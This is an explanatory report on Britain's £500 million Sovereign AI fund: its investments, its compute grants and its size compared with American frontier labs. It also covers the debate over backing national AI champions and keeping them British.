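# The debate over Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund and frontier capability

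## What is the Sovereign AI fund, and what is it meant to achieve?

The Sovereign AI fund is a venture fund of up to £500 million through which the British government takes stakes in UK artificial intelligence companies and gives them other help, such as free time on public supercomputers. It opened on 16 April 2026, managed by a government body called the Sovereign AI Unit. The name refers to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to control or shape the AI it relies on. People disagree about how much control sovereignty requires, and their views of the fund differ for related reasons. Critics call £500 million trivial compared with what American AI companies spend. Defenders reply that the government never meant to match that spending.

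The American companies in that comparison build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Each model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, computers have the model predict the next fragment of text, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this across trillions of fragments. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments needs around 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

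Compute is the processing power that does this work. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and it is often measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about four million hours for the example above, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel for weeks. The largest models need many times more compute, and developers also use compute for experiments and for running the finished model for its users. Frontier capability can mean the ability to build such models, or only access to models that someone else has built.

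### From action plan to fund

The fund grew out of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Keir Starmer's government published in January 2025. *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes the unit as a core pillar of that plan and includes "backing frontier model development" in its mandate. The Spending Review of June 2025 set aside up to £500 million for the unit, and in November the government named James Wise, a venture capitalist at Balderton Capital, as chair. Before the fund opened, £8 million went to OpenBind, a drug-discovery consortium, and £5 million to a fellowship programme called Encode, according to a letter to a House of Commons committee from Liz Kendall (2025), then technology secretary.

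When officials cite the £500 million total, they seldom say how long it has to last. The best indication is in the rules of a grants programme, where Sovereign AI (the name the fund publishes under) refers to spending "over the four-year period". That fits the Spending Review, which set capital budgets up to 2029–30. Spread evenly over four years, the total comes to £125 million a year.

The fund's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lasted three months after the launch. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and spread responsibility for technology policy across government in his first week. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that the change divided experts. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which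 tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, moved to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation moved to the business department, which was renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In September, ministers were still admitting that parts of DSIT had not been reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). The fact sheet does not mention the fund, but the Cabinet Office has published the fund's investment announcements since August, sometimes jointly with the business department.

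In *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer of May 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), explained that the fund makes equity investments through British Technology Investments Ltd, a government-owned company then under DSIT. An independent investment committee, rather than ministers, takes the great majority of decisions, and the company's board can take exceptional ones. Narayan said the fund's success would be judged by whether it grows and anchors strategically significant AI companies in the UK, draws in private capital, and strengthens the wider industry. He set no numerical target for any of these aims, which will make it hard to show later that the fund has failed.

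### What a company can get

Sovereign AI's home page offers early-stage equity investments of £1 million to £10 million on market terms, although its description for search engines gives a range of £1 million to £20 million. The lower ceiling seems to be the one used in practice, since the press notes to DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* also put typical investments at around £1–10 million, while adding that "every company's circumstances will be different". According to the same notes, the size of each stake is not public because the government treats it as commercially sensitive.

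The fund has also offered start-ups up to one million GPU-hours each, without taking shares in exchange for the compute. One million GPU-hours is enough to run about 114 chips continuously for a year, or 1,000 chips for six weeks. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, the hours come from Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol that belongs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's group of publicly funded AI supercomputers. Demand far exceeded supply, with more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours by June 2026. In *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), Sovereign AI announced that it would double the compute on offer, but gave no total in hours. It now lists the application round as closed.

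The grants pay for things that many companies can share, initially datasets and automated laboratories. The first round had only £9 million, in awards of £1 million or more, but Sovereign AI plans to raise total spending on the programme to as much as £160 million, subject to approval. Universities and research organisations can apply as well as companies. A project can recover all its eligible costs if it gives everyone open access and its creator will not exploit it commercially. A commercial project usually recovers half, or up to 70 per cent in special cases, and must raise the rest privately.

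On 31 August 2026 the government added a route to public contracts. The HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) opened four competitions, in which firms develop:

- systems that automate NHS workflows and help to coordinate care;
- technology that makes AI computing more efficient;
- secure links between data and frontier AI across defence systems;
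- tools for testing the security of AI agents, meaning systems that act with some autonomy.

Small firms often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover or cash reserves of larger rivals, so the scheme allows upfront payments where appropriate. Winners keep the intellectual property they create and can sell the product elsewhere. A contract may matter more to a young company than a modest investment, because it makes a government department a customer and lets other buyers see the product in use.

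The remaining help is administrative. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) promised each company up to ten free visas for research staff, with decisions within one working day. She also offered to cover the legal fees of start-ups that want to become UK companies.

It is not entirely clear which of these come out of the £500 million. In June 2026 Narayan described "around £500 million" as the backing for a package that combines equity, compute access, research funding and procurement. The grants appear to be part of that sum. The supercomputers are not, since a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* treats the expansion of the AIRR, at over £1 billion, as a separate commitment. The government also announced its £1.1 billion plan for AI chips and computing separately, in *A decisive shift to power British AI*. HM Treasury presented the procurement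 scheme as part of Sovereign AI's support but did not make clear whether the £100 million was new money. If the scheme and the full grants programme both come out of the £500 million, at most £240 million remains for buying shares, enough for 24 investments at the £10 million ceiling.

### What it has backed

The fund made its first equity investment in Callosum, a company with Cambridge origins that writes software to spread AI work across different types of chip, according to Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026). It also gave supercomputer time to six start-ups: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a blog post relaying the fund's announcement, puts their combined allocation at over three million GPU-hours. By June, applicants had asked for roughly twenty times that amount. In return for the compute, Public Sector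 Executive reported, the fund obtained rights of first refusal on possible future investments, so it can take a place in a later funding round before the company offers it to others.

By early June the fund had also backed two better-known companies, Ineffable Intelligence and Isomorphic Labs. Ineffable, led by the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, is trying to build systems that learn continuously and discover things absent from human-generated data. Of the fund's holdings, it comes closest to trying to build frontier models. Isomorphic, led by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, designs drugs with AI. By August, Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* also listed CuspAI, which uses AI to search for new materials, and OLIX, which designs chips for running AI models after training. OLIX was the fund's fifth equity investment, part of what the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK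 startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) called a "nine-figure fundraise". By then the fund had backed 11 start-ups, including those that received only compute.

Two more deals followed in November. Fractile, a chip designer in London and Bristol, raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, with money from the fund, the state-owned British Business Bank and private investors such as CapitalG, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The second deal, twelve days later, was with Agon, which builds a "virtual battlefield" for training and testing military AI. Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

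These totals are for whole funding rounds, and the fund's share of each is secret. An investment of £10 million, the fund's usual maximum, would make up less than 2 per cent of Fractile's round and buy about 0.2 per cent of the company. Fractile is also hard to describe as an early-stage investment. The fund's published remit includes growth-stage companies, but a small stake in a £5 billion business cannot have the same effect as the first investment in a new one.

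The fund's budget has grown since the launch, but official statements don't make clear by how much. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the fund an additional £60 million. Four days later, on Budget day, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that figure as confirmed. But when the Cabinet Office announced the Agon deal in November, it said the Budget had added £140 million. The larger figure may include money that the Treasury had listed under another heading, but this is a guess. The fund's ceiling is now either £560 million or £640 million. Some of the new money will extend the fund into "Physical and Industrial AI", which covers robots and factory systems.

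### The stated aim and the speeches

The fund set out its purpose a month after opening, in Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026). The paper proposes "concentrating resources where the UK has the potential to win" rather than trying to outspend larger economies. It argues that Britain does not need to be self-sufficient in every layer of AI, from chips to applications, and that a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry would shut out the best foreign technology. The fund will instead build a "sovereign edge" in a few fields where British companies might become indispensable to everyone else. These fields are medical research, efficient compute, AI for science, new kinds of model, and AI governance and safety.

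New kinds of model are on that list, so the strategy leaves room for a British company to build at the frontier. But Sovereign AI's home page specifies approaches that "don't require hyperscaler budgets", meaning budgets on the scale of the largest cloud companies. The hope is that someone like Silver will find a cheaper way. The strategy does not promise a British rival to the leading American models.

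Ministers have stated larger ambitions. In a March 2026 government press release titled *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, the then chancellor, Rachel Reeves, looked forward to future technologies "invented, built and deployed here in Britain". At the launch, Kendall told founders that Britain "must be an AI maker, not just an AI taker", and summed up her approach as "go big or go home". In her December 2025 letter, she had defined sovereign capability as whatever the UK needs "to become a global leader in AI", and had written of turning start-ups into "national AI champions", domestic companies that the state favours to help them compete internationally.

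In Parliament, where members can press for detail, the government has described the fund in terms much closer to the fund's own strategy. Narayan wrote in June that the fund "does not seek total self-sufficiency" and exists to increase Britain's "resilience, choice and influence". Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords exchange from a week earlier, in which the government's minister denied that the fund was meant to replace foreign cloud providers. One peer pointed out that France, Germany, South Korea and others were paying for their own sovereign models, and asked whether the fund might invest in a British one. The minister listed the fund's priority areas, including "next-generation AI labs and model development", but neither promised such a model nor ruled it out.

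Critics who call £500 million trivial are mostly judging the fund by the government's speeches, which promised to win the AI race. The obvious comparison for that promise is what the leading companies spend on building frontier models. The May strategy suggests a narrower test, which is whether cheques of up to £10 million, free compute and a first public contract can change the prospects of a few dozen companies.

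## Could £500 million, or £20 billion, put Britain at the frontier?

At $1.33 to the pound, the original £500 million is about $665 million, or $166 million a year over four years. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to estimates in *The finances of AI*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. It had spent $8.945 billion in the whole first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third-quarter rate amounts to about $40 billion a year, which is 240 times the fund's annual budget, and the entire fund would cover six days of that spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* records testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that his company would spend even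 more in 2026, about $50 billion.

Anthropic also raised about $81 billion in its share offering of November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 120 times the full £500 million, which is a fairer comparison than one year of the fund because both sums are capital to draw on over time. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company has spending commitments of more than $895 billion, about $448 billion of which fall before the end of 2030.

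| | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI fund, as launched (four years) | £500m ($665m) | £125m ($166m) |
| Industry request of September 2026 (five years) | £20bn ($27bn) | £4bn ($5.3bn) |
| Anthropic's compute, at the rate of late 2026 | – | £30bn ($40bn) |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | – | £38bn ($50bn) |
| Anthropic's share offering | £61bn ($81bn) | – |

The Sovereign AI Fund's home page now gives its size as "£600M+", which fits a total of £640 million better than £560 million. The increase since launch would buy less than two days of Anthropic's compute.

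The critics are right by a wide margin about annual spending, but the gap is recent. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, less than the fund's £500 million. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so any fixed public budget quickly becomes small by comparison.

### The price of one training run

A single training run costs much less than a year of a lab's operations. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates and puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At that price, £500 million could pay for a frontier run if the government spent it on nothing else.

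This is the most favourable comparison for the fund, but it omits most of the cost. The estimates spread the price of the hardware over its working life and count only the run's share, which assumes that somebody already owns a suitable cluster. They also exclude the work before the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research.

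A country content with something like last year's frontier model could skip much of that exploration, because reproducing a result is cheaper once someone else has found out what works. Even this route is getting more expensive. In an earlier study, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued, and found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs.

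### What a million GPU-hours can train

Few start-ups will get enough money from the fund to rent a large cluster. The more useful offer for training a model is up to one million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer. Three steps turn those hours into an amount of training:

1. One million GPU-hours is 1,000 chips running for 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.
2. An Nvidia H100, the type of chip in Isambard-AI, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data, so assume 40 per cent utilisation, which leaves 4 × 10¹⁴.
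3. One million hours contain 3.6 × 10⁹ seconds. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 350 times the start-up's allowance. Newer models have probably used more, because the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but developers seldom publish the figures. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal estimate on the forum LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a leading model of 2026, or some 900 times the allowance. Chips can run faster at lower precision, which might double the start-up's total but would still leave it far below both figures.

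Handing over the whole of Isambard-AI would not help much either. The machine has 5,444 of these chips, according to the government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a call for research proposals, so one million GPU-hours would occupy all of it for about 7.7 days. If every chip worked on one model all year, the machine would deliver about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and matching Grok 4 would take more than seven years. The start-ups that applied for compute by June asked for 67 million GPU-hours, or about 17 months of the entire machine.

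Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. With that many chips, OpenAI could have used a start-up's million GPU hours in about 35 minutes. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the study, had over 100 times as many chips as Isambard-AI.

These ratios rule out training a general-purpose frontier model from scratch on a single allocation. They matter less for a company modelling proteins or materials, which may not need a model nearly that large.

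### Lumen Sovereign

Cosine, a London start-up, is using half the maximum allocation to build what it calls "Britain's first fully sovereign frontier AI model". It announced the model, Lumen Sovereign, on 8 June 2026 in *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026), with support from BT, HSBC, BAE Systems, Lloyds, NatWest and others. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that the backers signed memoranda of understanding to help shape the design. The memoranda are some evidence of demand, but they are not orders. Cosine has about 30 employees and has raised $15 million, according to a press summary in its own newsroom.

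The compute budget is 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. By the arithmetic above, this yields about 7 × 10²³ operations, or one seven-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The budget would occupy the whole supercomputer for less than four days.

Lumen Sovereign's planned size sounds more like a frontier model's, but the computing budget would allow little training for a new model that large. Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control* promises versions with 1 trillion and 200 billion parameters. The model will be a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text. If, purely for illustration, 50 billion of the trillion parameters are active at a time, and each needs six operations per fragment, that whole budget would cover about 2.4 trillion fragments. The smaller version has to be trained from the same budget.

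Cosine's technical plan would get round the problem by "upcycling" an existing architecture. In AI research, upcycling usually means copying parts of a trained network, enlarging it and training it further, so the new model benefits from the compute used to train the old one. The plan also includes "continual pre-training", which again suggests a trained starting point. Yet Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that the model is being developed on Cosine's own datasets, "rather than being adapted from an existing open-source checkpoint" (a saved copy of a trained model). Both accounts could be true if Cosine is starting from its own model, but then it matters how that model was trained. If the starting point is somebody else's open-weight model, Lumen Sovereign could still be useful and secure, but Britain would not have shown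 that it can build such a model from scratch.

Cosine stresses sensitive work such as cybersecurity, money-laundering checks and the old programming languages still running in defence and banking. "Frontier" in this publicity doesn't mean matching the best models in the world at most tasks. Customers could run the model on their own machines with no internet connection. For a defence contractor that cannot legally send code to an American server, a weaker model it can run itself is more useful than a stronger one hosted there. The product is sensible, but calling it "frontier" is misleading unless it also performs near the top on independent tests.

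No such tests exist yet, because Cosine has not released the model. In July 2026 it was still asking the public which benchmarks to use (*Shaping UK Sovereign AI*, 2026). Cosine originally aimed to release the model by the end of 2026, but now promises on its website that it will be available from the first quarter of 2027. Tech.eu's *Cosine goes from benchmark leader to cornerstone of UK sovereign AI strategy* (2026) credits Cosine's earlier models with beating OpenAI's and Anthropic's on coding benchmarks, but those results concern different models and one kind of task.

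### The calls for more

Cosine also coordinated the best-known request for a larger budget. In September 2026 executives from companies including BT, Leonardo and HPE signed an open letter to Andy Burnham and Kanishka Narayan asking for at least £20 billion over five years. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the total would combine public investment, guaranteed government purchases and co-investment, so the Treasury would not have to provide it all in cash. The signatories want computing, power, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and strategic industries, as well as financial backing for British models and a faster route to public contracts. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) adds that they asked for a detailed plan within 90 days and a ten-year strategy with cross-party support.

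The £20 billion is a request rather than a costing, and those making it have a financial interest in it. Cosine has already received 500,000 GPU-hours through the fund and would be an obvious candidate for any money for British models, while BT sells networks and HPE sells supercomputers. They may still be right about Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers, but their interest is a reason to ask what the money would achieve.

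Spread evenly, £20 billion is about $5.3 billion a year. That is 13 per cent of what Anthropic now spends on compute, and slightly more than OpenAI's estimated research and development compute bill for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, so £20 billion spent on buildings and chips instead would pay for about 0.7 gigawatts, less than one of the largest modern sites. OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 a year later. By the early 2030s, the full £20 billion might give Britain the electrical capacity that OpenAI had in late 2024, with better chips. That would transform British public computing, but Britain would still be well short of the frontier unless the American companies stopped growing.

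The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, published *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*, a report on AI infrastructure, in July 2025. It argued for far more data-centre capacity in Britain but advised against competing to train frontier models. That implies using most of the new capacity to run models, including ones trained elsewhere.

The institute puts Britain's share of world compute at 3 per cent and the United States' at 75 per cent, but these figures may measure different things, so it is unsafe to conclude that America has exactly 25 times as much. A country's share of all data-centre capacity can differ greatly from its share of AI chips, which also depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71 per cent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. That total includes chips that Microsoft owns in a British data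 centre, which a count by location would assign to Britain.

In October 2026 the trade body UKAI, arguing for action, warned that Britain could become a "vassal state". Extra spending might reduce that dependence without putting Britain at the frontier. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) proposes that the fund back open-source developers in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth to build shared capability "that no single ally, Britain included, could fund alone". Pooling is the only one of these proposals that addresses the size of American budgets as a constraint on Britain, but several governments would have to agree on what to build and who controls it.

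### Public money outside the fund

The government also spends money on AI outside the £500 million fund. The Compute Roadmap of July 2025 promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030. In June 2026 the government announced a £1.1 billion package for chips and computing, including about £400 million to buy specialist AI chips, according to City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*.

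The roadmap's £2 billion and the June package's £1.1 billion add up to £3.1 billion, but this may count some money twice. Both cover public computing capacity, and the government has not made clear how much of the June package was new. If none of it was, the total would be only £2 billion. The £1 billion promised for expanding the AI Research Resource also appears to be part of the roadmap's £2 billion, so it should not be counted separately. Even £2 billion is four times the original fund, so critics who treat £500 million as Britain's whole AI budget understate it.

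Britain's public compute is still small by the standards of the leading labs. The government aims to expand it twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 H100s, close to the number Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2023. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) called £2 billion "modest" beside other countries' commitments and concluded that Britain would have to focus it carefully.

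Private companies have promised more. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* lists up to £2 billion over five years from the American chip company AMD and about £1.7 billion from Nebius, a cloud provider, among the pledges made alongside the June package. It also lists £2 billion from Nvidia, but Nvidia first announced that in September 2025. Ministers cannot direct these commitments, which don't belong in a total of public spending.

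### What a small fund might still change

Defenders of the fund point out that a small early investment can bring in much larger private ones. The fund has invested alongside private investors, most visibly in Fractile, but that does not show that it persuaded them to invest. City AM reported that British AI start-ups had raised more than $11 billion in 2026 by early June, when the fund was less than two months old. To show that it made a difference, the fund would need examples of companies that, without it, could not have raised the money or would have raised it later or abroad.

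Another hope is that a British company will make AI much cheaper to build or run. There is good evidence that costs can fall quickly. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Hardware is a sensible place to look for further savings, since servers account for about 60 per cent of the cost of owning a large AI data centre. The fund has taken stakes in chip designers in the hope of finding such savings.

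Cheaper methods would not necessarily close the gap, because American labs can also adopt published techniques and apply them with hundreds of times more compute. They could also buy a British company's chips. A breakthrough would favour Britain only if its inventors kept it secret or protected for long enough to build on it. So far, the fund's companies have given no public proof of such a breakthrough.

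The evidence is firmer for building on models that others have released. Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* describes improving an open model instead of paying for a new one. The main difficulty is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. One of the most successful remedies it reports was to train the model hard on the new tasks and then blend its weights, or parameters. A specialist company could do this for far less than a frontier training run costs.

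The approach is attractive because open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a broad set of benchmark scores to put the gap at about three months in early December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity, one of the fields where Cosine hopes to sell. A delay of a few months may be tolerable for anyone who needs access to strong AI more than the ability to build it, and downloading the weights doesn't require a £20 billion programme. But the leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, and its developer has no obligation to release the next one.

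## Should the state back national champions, and would they stay British?

Even with a much larger fund, the government would still have to decide which companies deserve public money, and the successful ones would still attract foreign buyers. Both objections apply to any policy of backing national champions. More capital could also be the wrong remedy if British AI companies' main problem is a lack of customers.

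### Can officials pick winners?

One economic argument against national champions is that officials usually know less about a company than its founders and specialist investors do, and don't lose their own money when they choose badly. Ministers also find it hard to abandon a company they have praised in public, so a failing champion can receive more subsidy instead of less. Even a good choice may achieve little if a private investor would otherwise have bought the same shares.

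Britain has tried to build a national champion in chips before. In 1978 the government's National Enterprise Board put £50 million into Inmos, a new company with a design centre in Bristol. Inmos produced an admired processor, the transputer, but never became a major chipmaker. The state sold its stake to Thorn EMI in 1984, and Thorn sold the company to the Franco-Italian firm SGS-Thomson in 1989. But former Inmos engineers later co-founded other Bristol chip companies, including XMOS and Graphcore, and Fractile now does some of its work in the city.

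Skills that spread in this way benefit the country but not the original shareholders, so private investors tend to underfund the work that produces them. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a briefing on the fund by the law firm Travers Smith, describes Labour's policy as influenced by the economist Mariana Mazzucato. She argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* that governments have financed much of the risky early work behind later private fortunes, and that the public should share in the rewards.

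Investors also have little reason to pay for national resilience. The University of Cambridge brief on AI sovereignty gives the example of AstraZeneca, whose presence in Britain helped when other countries restricted vaccine exports during the pandemic. That is a good argument for some domestic capacity, but AstraZeneca was already a large commercial company and did not owe its position to a state venture fund.

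The fund tries to solve the information problem by employing professional investors. Kendall promised at the launch that it would avoid the usual shuffling of decisions between departments, and its chair, James Wise, described his team in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) as "venture investors with a mandate". Private co-investors' willingness to risk their own money on a company is also useful evidence about it. But relying on co-investors makes displacement more likely, because the companies private investors already like need the government least.

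Research on other public venture funds has reached mixed conclusions. In a 2006 study, Douglas Cumming and Jeffrey MacIntosh found that Canada's tax-subsidised funds had crowded out so much private money that they may have shrunk the total supply of venture capital. In a 2015 international study, James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann found that companies with both government and private venture investors raised more money than those with private investors alone, and that public money mostly added to private money. The British fund looks more like this combination of public and private investment, which is encouraging. However, the 2015 study counted the sale of a company as a success. For a fund meant to increase British control, even a profitable sale to an American buyer could be a failure.

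British AI start-ups face no general shortage of venture capital for the fund to fill. They raised roughly £6 billion in 2025, according to City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs ‘British winners’*. The fund's original budget of £125 million a year would add about 2 per cent to that, even if the fund spent it all on shares. LexBlog reports that start-ups raised money faster in the first half of 2026, and at that pace the budget would add less than 1 per cent.

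Funding may be short at the later stages. City AM describes a long-standing pattern of British companies starting well, struggling to scale, and then selling early or moving abroad. Yet the fund usually invests in seed and Series A rounds, a start-up's first substantial fundraisings. Wise told Tech.eu that the fund's investments can change a company's course, which is plausible for a new company with a handful of staff. But they won't replace the £200 million that an American investor might offer five years later. The British Business Bank is better equipped to invest at that stage, since the 2025 Spending Review raised its total financial capacity to £25.6 billion.

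### Would the companies stay?

Sovereign AI cites DeepMind and Arm as Britain's standout technology successes. Both now have foreign owners. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 for a reported £400 million, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought the Cambridge chip designer Arm in 2016 for £24 billion. SoftBank later listed Arm in New York and kept about 90 per cent of the shares.

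DeepMind still has its headquarters in London after its sale to Google, and its former researchers have started British companies, including Ineffable Intelligence. But Google decides what DeepMind works on and who can use the results. Keeping it independent would also have been expensive. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, nearly as much as the entire Sovereign AI fund, and Google could afford to cover the losses.

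Arm's history shows how promises about location can work, and that they can expire. SoftBank gave legally binding undertakings to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and double its British workforce within five years. The undertakings expired in September 2021. Six months later, after regulators' opposition had ended an attempted sale to Nvidia, Arm announced plans to cut up to 15 per cent of its staff worldwide.

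Stuart Lauchlan applied this worry to the fund in a September 2026 column for the technology site diginomica, arguing that a company could grow on British state contracts and then sell itself to an American buyer. *From strategy to spend* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, had already raised the possibility that founders would take state support and then move to America. The procurement scheme would make a sale to an American buyer more lucrative, because the buyer would also get the supplier's intellectual property.

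Little in the fund's terms would prevent this. Darling's *Who owns the future?* reports freedom of information responses that his organisation, The New Contract, obtained shortly before Burnham became prime minister. They showed that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were American-owned, and that the government had attached no conditions to its investments. The ownership figure should be read with some caution, since a start-up with British founders and staff may have an American parent company only because American investors prefer one. But at least one of the fund's holdings, Isomorphic Labs, began in 2021 as a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent.

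The conditions on other kinds of support mainly concern where a company is when it applies. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* requires applicants for compute to do substantial research in Britain and bidders for contracts to be registered in the UK, but it lists no condition on a later sale or move. When a peer asked in June how the government would keep companies once they grew, the minister talked about making Britain "the best place to start, to scale and to stay", according to Westminster Brief's transcript. She mentioned public compute and procurement, but a buyer with enough money can outbid those incentives.

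Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* notes that other national funds often seek commitments to keep research at home. This is difficult for the British fund because it has promised to invest on market terms. American companies are often the highest bidders for British start-ups, so a restriction on selling to them lowers other shareholders' expected returns. Founders with a choice of investors would ask for something in return or take private money instead.

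An ordinary minority stake gives the government little protection. Shareholders need more than 25 per cent of the votes to block the most important resolutions in a British company, and £10 million rarely buys that much. Venture agreements also often contain "drag-along" rights, which let a majority force the remaining shareholders to join a sale. The fund's rights of first refusal don't help, because they concern investment in later rounds. If an American company bought one of the fund's holdings, the taxpayer would receive a share of the price but lose any influence over the company.

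A golden share carries a veto over named decisions, such as a takeover or moving the headquarters. The British government holds one in both BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. A golden share in an AI company could block its sale, but the other shareholders would have to accept it when the government invested, and it cannot stop engineers from resigning to work for an American competitor.

The United States tried something less absolute in August 2025, when its government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. *AI sovereignty and the Intel precedent* (Ramsay, Skene and colleagues, 2025) suggested that state ownership could become a primary tool of technology governance. The shares gave Washington little control, since it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It got stronger protection from a warrant, which lets it buy another 5 per cent at a fixed price if Intel gives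 up majority ownership of its factories. The Sovereign AI fund could ask for similar rights that apply if a company moves abroad. The company could still be sold, but the public would get more of the proceeds.

The government's broadest power comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers review, block or impose conditions on acquisitions, including some minority stakes and purchases of assets such as source code. Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sensitive fields. The AI category originally covered only advanced robotics, cybersecurity and systems for identifying or tracking things, but ministers can call in other deals for review.

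Under the National Security and Investment Act, ministers can intervene only over a risk to national security, and losing a promising company to an ally seldom poses one. In 2022 the government ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86 per cent of Newport Wafer Fab, Britain's largest chip factory. Vishay, an American company, eventually bought the factory. The Act also doesn't let ministers stop a company from hiring a start-up's staff, who may be most of what a buyer wants in AI.

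### Is money the constraint?

ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, published its brief in November 2025, five months before the fund opened, after consulting people from industry, government, academia and civil society. The brief argues that Britain supports the supply of AI through research, compute and investment, while its public bodies keep buying from established foreign companies. British start-ups therefore lack the revenue and practical testing they need to grow, so they are sold or move abroad. The brief calls the result "managed dependence", in which Britain has access to good technology but little say over it.

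One of the brief's more persuasive points is that a country cannot "bank" AI capability for later, because models become outdated and researchers lose touch with practical problems unless somebody uses the product. Its evidence that a lack of customers is the main constraint is weaker. It cites Tract, an AI start-up that closed after two years and whose founders called the British market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". Founders of a failed company have a reason to blame the market, but Rangarajan, of the cross-party think tank Policy Connect, reports similar complaints from several sectors that slow procurement drives companies abroad.

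The brief mainly recommends that government become an "anchor customer", a dependable early buyer whose orders help a company grow. It also recommends using competition law to stop large suppliers from locking customers in, and rewriting partnerships with foreign AI companies to include joint development and knowledge transfer. Someone in government would need to coordinate these policies, which is harder now that Burnham's reorganisation has divided technology policy among more departments.

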